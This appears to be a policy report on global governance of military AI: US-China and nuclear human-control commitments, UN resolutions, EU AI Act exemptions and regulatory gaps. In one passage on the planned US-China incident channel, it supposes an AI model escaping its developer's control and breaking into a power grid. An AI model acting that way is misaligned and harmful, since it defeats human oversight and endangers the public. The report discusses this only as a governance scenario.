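How a limit is worded matters as much as whether it exists. OpenAI published a clause from its Pentagon agreement that bars its system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The clause gives the company a contractual claim if the Pentagon breaks its own rules. But the Pentagon can change its policy without asking OpenAI.

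## What have the major military powers agreed on, including nuclear weapons?

The United States, Russia and China have no joint agreement on military AI. In 2023 the United States won wide support for a voluntary declaration, but neither Russia nor China endorsed it, and the United States has since stopped working on it. The United States and China have also reached two modest understandings, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons and that the two governments will set up a channel for AI incidents. Most nuclear-armed states promise human control in some form, but six of the nine voted against a UN resolution that demanded it.

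### The Political Declaration

The United States announced the Political Declaration on the last day of the first REAIM summit, in February 2023. Mahmoud Javadi and Michal Onderco, writing for the European Leadership Network, report that the announcement surprised the organisers. In their view, Washington wanted to build a coalition around its own idea of responsible military AI, largely because of its rivalry with China.

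American officials briefed other governments through the autumn, and in November 2023 the State Department announced that 47 states had endorsed the Declaration (Vergun, *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*). Javadi and Onderco counted 51 by January 2024, including every member of the European Union, and a few more joined later. Britain and France endorsed it. China, Russia and India did not, so if the aim was to change China's behaviour, the Declaration could do so only indirectly.

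According to the preamble in Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' copy of the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, military AI must comply with international law, and its use must stay within "a responsible human chain of command and control". Ten measures follow. Besides adopting these principles in their armed forces, states should:

- take steps such as legal reviews, and consider how AI could help protect civilians;
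- have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, including weapons;
- take appropriate care and try to reduce unintended bias;
- train users to understand a system's limits and resist automation bias;
- define what each system is for, and test it for those uses throughout its life;
- keep methods and data open to audit by their own defence staff;
- be able to detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off.

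An army that followed all these practical steps would probably make fewer mistakes. But each government decides what care and testing are "appropriate". Only its own staff can audit the software, and it doesn't have to report the results to anyone. The United States wrote the measure on training, but Pentagon investigators reportedly still found overreliance on AI behind the Minab strike.

The first version of the Declaration also committed states to keep humans in control of, and involved in, all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. The version that governments endorsed in November 2023 left this out. The change made little difference to most endorsers, which have no nuclear weapons, but it removed the one sentence that would have committed Britain, France and the United States to this in front of some 50 other governments.

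### How the endorsers worked together

The endorsers held their first full meeting in March 2024 at the University of Maryland and set up three working groups. The United States and Bahrain led the group on assurance, which means checking that a system works as intended. Canada and Portugal led the group on accountability, and Austria led the group on oversight. UN Web TV's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, the listing for a UN side event, describes exchanges between experts, sharing of good practice and help for less experienced states.

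This was probably the most useful part of the process. "Rigorous testing" means little to a defence ministry that has never tested a machine-learning system, but an engineer from another army can explain how many trials to run and what to record.

Just Security reports that the United States has since suspended its efforts on the Declaration, despite considerable support among like-minded states. The endorsements still stand, because no government has to withdraw one, but the Declaration has lost its organiser. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, suggest that REAIM take over some of the training and advice. Horowitz worked on these policies at the Pentagon when the United States launched the Declaration, so he knows the work well and has a stake in it.

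Supporters of exchanges between armed forces argue that these forces mostly want to learn how to use AI safely and effectively, and that without exchanges each will write its own haphazard policy. The middle powers that created REAIM could run workshops, but they would find it harder to replace American experience, since few other armed forces have used AI on the scale seen in the campaign against Iran.

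### The same words in NATO and Chinese texts

NATO, the military alliance of the United States, Canada and 30 European countries, adopted six principles for military AI in October 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability means people can detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off. The principles closely follow the Pentagon's 2020 list, and several of the Declaration's measures use nearly the same wording. Allies that endorsed the Declaration therefore took on few new commitments.

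NATO buys shared systems, including a version of Maven, so it can write its principles into a contract, which the Declaration's endorsers as a group could not do. But the principles don't give the alliance control over a member's own operations, such as the American strikes on Iran.

In a December 2021 paper for the CCW's parties, China urged governments, above all the major powers, to develop military AI prudently and not to use it to seek absolute military advantage. It also wanted weapon systems to remain under human control. China has since built its own coalition on AI more generally. In July 2026 it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*.

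All these texts call for "responsible" military AI, but the word means different things in them. In the Declaration, it mostly concerns how an army tests its software, trains its people and supervises their work, while in the Chinese paper it also concerns what a major power wants the software for. A well-tested targeting system could meet the American standard and fail the Chinese one if its owner used it to pursue military dominance. China's standard is convenient for a country that is trying to catch up, and hard to apply because every army wants some advantage.

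"Human control" is more problematic. The Declaration relies on the chain of command and on users' informed judgements, so an operator may release a weapon that then selects its own target. In 2022 China proposed banning only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, though its language sounds stricter than the Declaration's. It listed five features of such weapons: they are lethal, no human intervenes during the whole task, nobody can stop them, they strike indiscriminately, and they learn in ways that exceed human expectations.

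China's proposal seems to ban only weapons that have all five features. If so, it would cover almost nothing that an army would want to buy. Any weapon with an off switch would be exempt. So would the radar-hunting munition, because it looks for one kind of military target and doesn't learn. China can therefore support a ban on autonomous weapons while continuing to develop most of them.

In the Declaration, "transparent" means that an army's own staff can inspect how a system works. UN diplomats usually use "transparency" to mean that governments share information with each other. An army could therefore be fully transparent in the Declaration's sense while sharing nothing with a rival.

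### What the United States and China agreed in 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese delegation complained about American restrictions on its technology industry. They issued no joint statement, and President Biden's term ended without a second round.

The more important result came on 16 November 2024, when Biden met President Xi Jinping in Lima. Both governments reported that the leaders had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons and agreed that countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

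China had not made such a commitment with the United States before, so the sentence was a real step, though a very narrow one. It covers the decision to use a nuclear weapon but not the software used to warn leaders of an attack. The leaders signed no treaty and set up no body to work out what the commitment required. The sentence doesn't require either side to show the other how its systems work.

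### From an alert proposal to an agreed channel

The next step, almost two years later, concerned AI in general. On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), the discussion left out American export controls on chips, and Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal.

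Four days later, China's commerce ministry said the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI, which is true only if the 2024 Geneva meeting doesn't count. On the same day, President Trump wrote of AI that "I want to leave it exactly where it is" and said China agreed. Roytburg reports that a few hours later Xi, standing beside Trump, called for development that kept AI "under human control".

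By 26 September the United States and China had turned the proposal into an agreement to establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts, which match closely. The White House used "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and promised the next exchange by November, while Beijing used "AI" and said "in November".

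They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's account in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). As with the channel, they promised to do this later.

On 10 November Bessent said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to maintain human oversight, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports. A week later the talks were still due. Public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

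The channel seems to be meant mainly for incidents with advanced AI models, whether or not they involve armed forces. If a Chinese company's model escaped its developer's control and broke into an American power grid, a quick warning from Beijing could keep Washington from treating the intrusion as an attack. The planned memorandum between the armed forces seems better suited to an incident in which the software on a Chinese military drone mistakes an American patrol aircraft for a target. Neither arrangement, as the governments have described it, deals specifically with AI in nuclear command and control.

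Even a well-staffed channel has limits. A government may wait too long to send a warning, because doing so admits that it has lost control of something. The government that receives the warning has to decide whether to believe it, since an attacker would also blame its software. The other side may also refuse to answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary.

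These are reasons to settle the details early, before either side has anything to explain. Trump's dislike of international rules need not get in the way, because exchanging warnings doesn't require either government to restrict its own models. On 19 November he again rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

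### The Shenzhen summit

That same day, Trump and Xi met President Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen, China, to discuss nuclear risks. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, had expired in February.

The leaders of China, Russia and the United States declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The full text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), doesn't mention AI. Lotz notes in *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal* (2026) that it also contains no arms reductions or timetable for negotiations.

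China has little reason to accept limits on warhead numbers. It has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). A promise of human control avoids that problem because it would apply equally to an arsenal of any size. The leaders could have repeated the sentence from Lima and added Russia, but they didn't. They will have another chance if the new dialogue takes place.

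### What each nuclear-armed state promises

| State | Public position |
|---|---|
| United States | A human stays "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use (2022) |
| Britain | Human political control of nuclear weapons at all times, whatever AI its strategic systems use (2022) |
| France | Human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use, in a joint paper with Britain and the United States (2022) |
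| China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (2024, with the United States) |
| Russia | Its nuclear doctrine reserves the decision for the president |
| India | Only the civilian political leadership can authorise nuclear retaliation (2003) |
| Pakistan | A National Command Authority under the prime minister controls nuclear weapons |
| Israel | Does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons |
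| North Korea | A 2022 law gives command to Kim Jong Un but provides for an "automatic" strike if an attack endangers the command system |

The joint American, British and French commitment is the broadest. It covers "informing" a decision, which includes telling a president that missiles are on their way, so it applies to at least part of the early-warning system. But it is limited to "critical" actions, and each government can judge for itself which actions those are. The joint text doesn't rule out software that filters radar data, as long as a person checks the result.

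The Russian and Indian doctrines identify who decides whether to use nuclear weapons but don't mention AI. Naming a decision-maker gives less assurance than it may seem to, because a leader can decide in advance. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on launch orders if an attack killed the leadership. Accounts describe duty officers in a bunker who would make the final choice. If software replaced those officers, a president who switched the system on before an attack could still count as having made the decision.

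North Korea's law raises the same question more openly. The law's word "automatic" may mean only that officers have standing orders to fire, with no computer involved. Either way, the purpose is to persuade an enemy that killing Kim would not prevent retaliation. According to Roytburg, Pakistan's foreign minister told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that the priority was to "retain human judgment and control" over AI, but the remark was about AI in general.

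Some of these promises have support in domestic law. In December 2024, the US Congress made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action. A later Congress can change that policy without consulting any other country.

Britain, France and the United States submitted their joint paper to the 2022 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 treaty that recognises five nuclear-weapon states and commits the other parties not to acquire nuclear weapons. Like the CCW, these conferences work by consensus, and the 2022 conference ended without a final document because Russia objected to the draft. The three governments' commitment therefore did not become part of an agreed NPT text.

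### The vote on resolution 80/23

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, its first on AI in nuclear command and control. In the non-binding resolution, the Assembly demanded that, until states eliminate all nuclear weapons, "human control and oversight is maintained over command, control and communications systems", including systems that use AI. It also encouraged states to study the risks together.

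The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records a vote of 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The First Committee had approved the draft by 115 to 8, also with 44 abstentions. The opponents in the full Assembly were the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan did not vote against it.

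Only 69% of the states taking part supported the resolution, compared with 94% for the wider resolution on military AI on the same day. The result looks much more like the vote on the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which the Assembly backed by 119 to 45, with 12 abstentions. The totals suggest that the old dispute over nuclear disarmament mattered more than any disagreement about AI, though they don't prove that the same countries voted the same way.

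As Klare suggests, the Trump administration's opposition to international controls on AI can explain the American vote. But Britain and France neither opposed the wider resolution nor abstained on it, so their objection to the narrower one must have had more to do with nuclear weapons.

The text suggests two likely reasons. One is the reference to eliminating nuclear weapons, which Britain and France regard as a distant goal but supporters of the ban treaty regard as an urgent duty. The other is the resolution's scope. The three Western powers promise human control over actions critical to a decision, while the resolution covers the systems themselves. Read literally, the resolution could include a program that reroutes a message when an antenna fails. A government could reply that a technician oversees the whole network, but it might not want to debate this with 118 other governments.

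If the demand covered only the final order to launch, a president could comply while relying entirely on a machine's mistaken report of an attack. Supporters therefore worded it more broadly, which addresses that danger but loses the support of the governments that own the weapons.

The same demand came up again a year later, on 4 December 2026, when the 75 countries committed to the ban treaty called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control and warned of the risks of AI in command systems, according to Lederer (2026), in *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use*. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away from the conference. The treaty's parties have given up nuclear weapons, so they have no launch systems to which the demand could apply.

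### Why states that promise human control resist a binding rule

Presumably no president wants a computer to decide on nuclear war. In *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism*, Pearson argues that neither the United States nor China seems willing to give up a technological advantage for the sake of caution. That explains their resistance to limits on targeting software better than it explains the nuclear case, since giving up control over one's own nuclear weapons is a doubtful advantage.

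Verification is a more serious obstacle. New START allowed up to 18 inspections a year, in which inspectors could count the warheads on a missile. To confirm that a human controls a launch system, inspectors would have to examine its software and procedures. No government will show a rival how its launch orders travel, because the rival could use the information to block them. A technician could also install different software the day after the inspectors left.

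Some ambiguity is also useful to a nuclear power. Russia and North Korea may want their enemies to believe that retaliation would follow even if the leadership were dead. A treaty that required a living person to approve each launch would weaken that threat, and might give an enemy a stronger reason to attack the leaders first.

The five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises have also long resisted letting a majority of states without such weapons set conditions for them, and a binding rule on AI could become a precedent for other rules. According to Just Security, Russia said at the UN exchanges in Geneva in June 2026 that it could accept talks on military AI if they ran by consensus and included all the major powers. It suggested holding them in the UN Disarmament Commission, which could not meet formally that year because the United States had objected to putting emerging technologies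 on its agenda.

A treaty limited to the final launch decision is still possible, and the Global Commission recommended something close to this before the A Coruña summit. Governments could not verify compliance, but they would gain little by cheating. If Russia automated its launch decisions, the United States would not become safer by doing the same. A country that already intends to keep a human in charge would therefore give up almost nothing by accepting the rule, even if it distrusted the others.

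Such a treaty would make existing promises harder for a new government to drop, a protection that the Political Declaration's fate suggests may be needed. It could also commit Russia, whose doctrine doesn't mention AI, but it would not cover early-warning systems.

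## Which military uses of AI does no forum cover?

Almost every military use of AI falls under some forum, because the General Assembly's resolutions on military AI, REAIM and the Political Declaration cover the whole subject. But they offer only recommendations and promises. The binding rules governments have written specifically for AI leave out military use, and so do the UN's new bodies on civilian AI. The law of war still applies to every attack in an armed conflict, whatever software the attacker used.

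The hardest cases are commercial software that an army adapts and security work that is not clearly military, such as border surveillance or spying.

### The exclusions in European law

The EU AI Act of 2024 bans a few uses of AI and sets duties for companies that sell riskier systems and for organisations that use them. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) calls it the first legally binding international regulation of AI.

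Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, exempts AI systems sold or used "with or without modification exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption applies regardless of who sells or uses the system, so it covers private contractors as well as defence ministries.

The preamble to the EU AI Act justifies the military exemption partly on the ground that public international law is "the more appropriate legal framework" for military AI, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*. This is a good reason to leave the rules on air strikes to the law of war, but a weaker reason to exempt the software's design, because the law of war has few rules on how to document a program or monitor its errors, which are among the main things the Act regulates.

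Many products have both civilian and military uses. Suppose a fire service buys an image-recognition program to find wildfires, and an army buys the same program to find tanks. The army's use is exempt from the Act even if the army changes nothing in the program, as a passage of the preamble on DATUREX's site confirms. The Act still applies to the civilian product, so the seller can't escape its duties by selling a few copies to an army. But the seller doesn't have to keep the civilian safeguards in the army's version.

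The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. States that ratify it must ensure that the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. But under Article 3, matters relating to national defence "do not fall within the scope of this Convention". The negotiators had little choice, because the organisation's founding statute of 1949 has a similar exclusion.

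The convention's exception for national security is narrower. A government doesn't have to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, but those activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law. An army's targeting software is therefore outside the convention, while a government can choose whether to apply the convention to its intelligence agency.

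### The UN's civilian AI bodies

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The activities of both are "limited to the non-military domain" under the Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The panel's 40 experts summarise research in a yearly report that may not prescribe policy. The Dialogue brings together governments, companies and others for up to two days a year.

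The exclusion became broader during the negotiations. In the UN's June 2025 draft, it applied only to the resolution itself. The 17 July draft extended it to the activities of the panel and the Dialogue. Under the June wording, the experts could have argued that they were free to examine targeting software in a later report, but the final wording rules that out.

The panel's findings can still matter to armed forces. If it reports how often language models invent facts, a defence ministry can use the figure when deciding what to buy. But the panel can't study how the same models perform in a targeting cell. That also limits António Guterres's proposal to use these bodies to build cooperation.

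The UN General Assembly's first resolution on military AI, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, has the opposite exclusion. It covers a system's whole life, including its sale and procurement, but "does not cover artificial intelligence in the civilian domain". A language model that drafts marketing emails for one customer and summarises intelligence for another is both civilian and military, and neither process tracks it from one customer to the next. Chesterman (2026) notes in *Architecture Without an Architect* that experts on civilian and military AI also mostly hold their debates separately.

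A Russian draft resolution of November 2026 also leaves out military use. It endorses the UN as a place where governments can discuss how civilian AI might serve development, and also deals with support for the panel and the Dialogue. The Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions, approved it by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports 47 abstentions, citing a UN press release, while Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН: Россия добилась принятия резолюции по ИИ* (2026) reports 42. The UN figure is more likely to be right. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December.

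Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the draft. The EU objected that the draft was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions had begun. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. The Russian diplomat Dmitry Chumakov accused Western countries of trying to delay important decisions.

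Leaving out military AI has not made agreement easier. The Dutch and South Korean resolution on military AI won more than twice as many votes in committee that autumn as the Russian text. In February, the United States had also voted against the members of the scientific panel, even though the panel can neither examine military uses of AI nor recommend policy. The Assembly approved them by 117 to 2, according to AP (2026).

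### Cyber operations, biological and chemical weapons, and space

Some older agreements apply to AI when it contributes to something they already regulate. For example, UN members have agreed on eleven voluntary norms for behaviour in cyberspace, including one that states should not knowingly damage another country's critical infrastructure. An attack on a power grid would violate that norm whether a person or an AI agent found the way in.

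A UN working group on cyber security ended in July 2025 with a consensus report that named AI among the technologies that could create new risks. The group also agreed on a permanent forum to continue the talks. The forum can discuss attacks on military AI, such as tampering with the data that a targeting program learns from, but it cannot make binding rules. It will also have trouble keeping up with new attacks. According to EconoTimes, Microsoft executive Frederick Humphries told the Security Council in November 2026 that the median time between the discovery of a security weakness and a working attack was now under 24 hours.

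The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development and production of germs and toxins as weapons, "whatever their origin or method of production". A viral weapon designed with AI is therefore as illegal as any other biological weapon. The convention has no inspectors. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce it with an AI verification system. This effort would use AI to detect violations but would not set rules for AI itself.

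The Chemical Weapons Convention also bans weapons regardless of how they were designed, and it does have inspectors, from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). In an experiment published in 2022, researchers at an American drug company told a program that normally avoids toxic molecules to look for them instead. It proposed 40,000 in less than six hours, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers made none of them. Inspectors can look for stocks of a chemical and the equipment to make it, but they are unlikely to find a list of molecules on a laptop. The OPCW has since set up a temporary expert group on AI.

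The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit, but it permits reconnaissance satellites and has no rule on software that searches their images for targets. The UN's main space committee deals with peaceful uses, so military questions go mostly to the First Committee. In 2025 that committee addressed AI and the security of outer space in separate texts. A government worried about AI that steers one satellite towards another could raise the issue under either subject, but neither discussion has produced a binding rule on it.

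### A language model inside a targeting tool

Suppose a company sells a language model to businesses in Europe. A defence contractor builds the model into a program like Maven, which summarises intelligence and suggests targets. An officer approves one of the suggested targets, a building, and an aircraft bombs it.

The company has duties under the AI Act as long as it sells the model in the EU for civilian use. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* confirms that the Act applies to providers of general-purpose models. They must document how a model works, for example, and those with the most powerful models must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents. But the Act doesn't require anyone to find out whether the model drops the dates from old intelligence reports. If the company trained a separate model only for armed forces, it would probably be exempt, though Article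 2(3) mentions AI "systems" but not models.

The contractor's targeting tool is outside the AI Act, the Council of Europe convention and the mandates of the UN's civilian bodies. It is also outside the CCW talks, though that could change if the army connected it to a munition that attacked without waiting for approval.

REAIM, the Political Declaration and the General Assembly's talks on military AI all cover the tool, but none of them binds the army. The Assembly's resolution on nuclear command and control would matter only if nuclear forces used the tool.

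The strike itself must comply with the law of war, and the program's recommendation does not relieve the officer or the state of that duty.

Companies that supply AI to armies face few international rules on what they sell. The Assembly's resolution mentions sale and procurement but imposes no duties on companies, and UNIDIR's guidelines for industry are unfinished and voluntary. Company staff who knowingly help to commit a war crime can be guilty of one, but that is difficult to prove against an engineer who wrote a summarising function two years before a strike.

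About 40 countries coordinate their arms export controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose control list includes software specially designed for military command and intelligence. The arrangement isn't a treaty, but its members put the list into their own laws. The contractor would probably need a licence to sell the targeting tool abroad, while the company that made the general-purpose model probably wouldn't need one to sell the model. Licensing controls who may buy the tool but doesn't address how often it is wrong.

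Suppose the building was a barracks ten years ago and is a clinic today, and the model left the date out of its summary. The company had no duty to test for this, and the contractor had only voluntary guidance. The officer, or whoever planned the attack, was the first person with a binding international duty that clearly applied to the mistake. That person had to do everything feasible to verify the target, but by then the date was no longer on the screen.

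### An autonomous drone

A drone that finds and attacks its own targets in a war gets more diplomatic attention than the targeting tool, because the CCW talks and Austria's resolutions deal specifically with such weapons. The AI Act does not apply to the drone, and of the rules that do, only the law of war is binding.

If a pilot marks the target and the software only completes the attack, the drone falls outside the CCW definition, but REAIM and the Political Declaration still cover it. If police fly the same drone against smugglers outside an armed conflict, human rights law applies instead of the law of war. It is stricter, because police may generally kill only when that is strictly unavoidable to protect life. In the EU, the AI Act could also apply to the police drone, since fighting crime is not in itself a military or national security purpose.

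### Border surveillance by an interior ministry

Suppose an interior ministry puts cameras on towers along a border in peacetime, and software alerts guards when it detects someone crossing. The ministry isn't part of the armed forces and nobody is attacking anyone, so most military forums have no reason to discuss the system.

Regions differ on which uses of AI count as military. At REAIM's regional consultations in 2024, governments in Latin America and the Caribbean included border security, law enforcement and organised crime because these reflect the region's security problems. Afina asks whether the "military domain" has clear boundaries. In countries where soldiers patrol the border and fight drug gangs, principles that cover only conventional warfare would miss much of what the army does.

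The EU's AI Act applies to police and border authorities. It classifies many systems that detect or identify people for migration control as high-risk and sets requirements for their testing, record-keeping and human oversight. The EU (2026) has postponed these requirements until 2 December 2027 in an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus.

The ministry could try to avoid them by arguing that the towers protect national security. Vogiatzoglou's Verfassungsblog article *The AI Act National Security Exception* points out that national security and public security are hard to separate in practice. The EU's highest court has held that EU law applies when a government makes private companies carry out national security measures in a field that EU law touches. A ministry that orders a phone company to hand over location data therefore has a weaker claim to be outside EU law than one that only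 runs its own cameras. The AI Act's exemption is worded more broadly than the court's rulings, so a future judgment could narrow it.

The campaign group Statewatch argues more broadly in *Automating Authority* that the EU is building the infrastructure for police and border AI "away from the public eye". The Act gives this claim some support, because authorities register high-risk systems for law enforcement and migration in a section of the EU's database that the public can't see. Even so, binding rules written for AI apply to these systems, but not to any targeting tool.

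The exemption depends on purpose, so replacing the guards with soldiers would not automatically exempt the towers. Soldiers who use the cameras to stop migrants are doing police work. If they also watch for enemy troops, the system's purpose is still not exclusively military, so the Act should apply to its use for migration control.

### How the rules apply to each system

In the table, "binding" means a legal duty, "voluntary" means agreed principles that nobody has to follow, "discussion" means talks or reports, and "no" means the subject is normally outside the forum's remit. The drone selects its own targets in a war, and the border towers operate in peacetime. The table omits the cyber, biological, chemical and space agreements because they would apply only if, for example, someone hacked the tool or armed the drone with a nerve agent.

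| Rules or forum | Model on the civilian market | Targeting tool | Strike | Supplier | Autonomous drone | Border surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IHL | No | Binding on its use in attacks | Binding | Rarely | Binding | No |
| EU AI Act | Binding | No | No | Binding for civilian sales | No | Binding |
| Council of Europe convention | Binding on parties | No | No | Through national law, for civilian sales | No | Binding on parties, with a national security exception |
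| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Discussion | No | No | Discussion of civilian sales | No | Discussion |
| CCW | No | No | No | No | Voluntary | No |
| General Assembly resolutions on military AI and autonomous weapons | No | Discussion | Discussion | Discussion | Discussion | Unclear |
| Security Council | Discussion | Discussion | Discussion | Discussion | Discussion | No |
| REAIM | No | Voluntary | Voluntary | Discussion | Voluntary | Discussion in one region |
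| Political Declaration and NATO principles | No | Voluntary | Voluntary | No | Voluntary | No |
| UNIDIR's industry guidelines | No | No | No | Voluntary, in draft | Maker only, in draft | No |

### Where only general law applies

The law of war covers attacks well because its rules apply whatever technology is used. An army that bombs a clinic based on a language model's output has to answer the same legal questions as one that relied on a paper map. The law regulates much less of what happens before an attack. States must train their forces in the law, and parties to Additional Protocol I must review new weapons in peacetime, but no rule sets an acceptable error rate for software that compiles a list of possible targets years before a war.

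Intelligence agencies come closest to falling outside every set of AI rules. The AI Act exempts their national security work, and the Council of Europe convention lets states exclude it. The Political Declaration and REAIM are about armed forces, which may not include a civilian spy agency. Such agencies sometimes kill people, as the CIA has with drones in Pakistan and Yemen. If an agency used AI to choose whom to strike, the law of war would apply in an armed conflict and human rights law outside one, but its government could reasonably say that it had made no commitments covering that use of AI.

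## Why do the forums not add up to coherent rules?

The forums have not produced coherent rules mainly because the states with the most advanced military AI don't want binding limits on it. The forums' design makes this worse, because consensus lets a few governments block a treaty in Geneva and narrow mandates mean that no forum covers some uses of AI. But the United States and Russia have opposed binding rules in forums that work quite differently, so a better-designed forum would probably not have changed their position.

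### Four tests of coherence

Coherent rules would use the same definitions throughout. An army could carry out one duty without violating another. The rules would leave no large gaps, and the states that build and use the most military AI would take part.

Military AI lacks agreed definitions. A gun that shoots down missiles is an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition but may not be under the Geneva text, which requires loss of life. The meanings of "responsible" and "transparent" also vary between documents.

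The duties, by contrast, are compatible. An army can obey the law of war and follow NATO's principles, the Political Declaration and the A Coruña recommendations all at once. Rules in other fields have conflicted. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, give the example of hydrofluorocarbons. From 1987 the treaty that protects the ozone layer encouraged countries to switch to these gases, although they strongly warm the climate, and states took almost three decades to agree on a correction. Military AI has avoided such conflicts partly because so few of its rules are binding, and rules that require little are easy to follow together.

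The forums leave large gaps, above all for decision-support systems. No binding rule written for AI covers their military use. Participation is also weak. The United States, Russia and China have never all supported the same REAIM document. All three accepted the September 2026 text in Geneva, but it creates no obligations.

An officer using Maven is therefore more likely to find no specific binding rule than to find two contradictory ones.

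### What theories of overlapping institutions predict

Political scientists call an arrangement like this a regime complex, a set of partly overlapping institutions on one issue, with none ranked above the others. Raustiala and Victor developed the idea in *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (2004) by studying who owns seeds and plant genes. Five sets of international rules covered the subject, including a trade agreement that protects patents and a convention on biodiversity. Different groups of governments and officials had negotiated them at different times.

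They expected four things of a regime complex, and military AI shows all of them to some degree:

- Existing arrangements shape new ones. The CCW's parties decided to discuss autonomous weapons in 2013, four years before Project Maven began, and their talks still leave out software that only advises a commander.
- Governments look for the forum that suits them best.
- Rules from different forums fit together badly, so negotiators add clauses to mark the boundaries. The UN's scientific panel on AI may not study military uses, and the Assembly's first resolution on military AI leaves out civilian ones.
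- Negotiators agree on broad wording and leave the details to practice, as they did in Geneva with "control and human judgment".

With seeds, governments could later adjust the formal rules to match the solutions that had worked. This is harder with targeting software because armies keep most of their procedures secret. Other governments can't easily learn how an army interprets "judgment" or whether its interpretation prevents mistakes.

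Keohane and Victor (2010), in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, expect states to build one comprehensive regime when nearly all the most powerful actors have similar interests across a broad subject. If interests differ, or the subject contains several distinct problems, states build separate arrangements at different times and then resist changing them. Military AI fits this description well. A false missile warning, a drone that picks its own targets and a chatbot that leaves the date out of a report are different problems, and a government may want strict rules for one and none for another. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported that many observers expected overlapping institutions for AI in general, shaped by the interests of powerful governments and companies.

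Benvenisti and Downs argue in *The Empire's New Clothes* that powerful states maintain and even promote fragmentation because it preserves their dominance. Weak states could bargain better by trading support across issues. Suppose Kenya mainly wants help with testing the systems it buys, while Austria mainly wants a ban on weapons that target people. Each could back the other's proposal in a forum that handled both subjects, but they have less to trade when REAIM deals with testing and the CCW deals with weapons.

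According to Benvenisti and Downs, powerful states use four strategies to keep international rules fragmented. They prefer many narrow agreements to a few broad ones, negotiate at one-off or infrequent meetings, avoid creating independent officials or judges, and move to another forum when the old one starts to favour weaker states.

Cihon and colleagues applied this literature to AI and found no general answer to whether one central body would do better. They also warn, "The problem may not be structural, but geopolitical," in which case redesigning institutions might not fix military AI. This can be partly checked, because if structure is the main cause, governments should behave differently where the structure is different.

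### Narrow mandates

If narrow mandates were the main cause, each forum would have strong rules on its core subject and gaps at the edges, and forums with broad mandates would do best.

The forums' divided mandates explain only part of the problem. The worst gaps do lie along boundaries, such as the one between a weapon and the software that recommends its target. But states have discussed autonomous weapons under the CCW for more than a decade without agreeing on a binding rule, even though these weapons are clearly within its mandate. The General Assembly, the Security Council and REAIM can discuss almost any military use of AI, and they have not produced a binding rule either.

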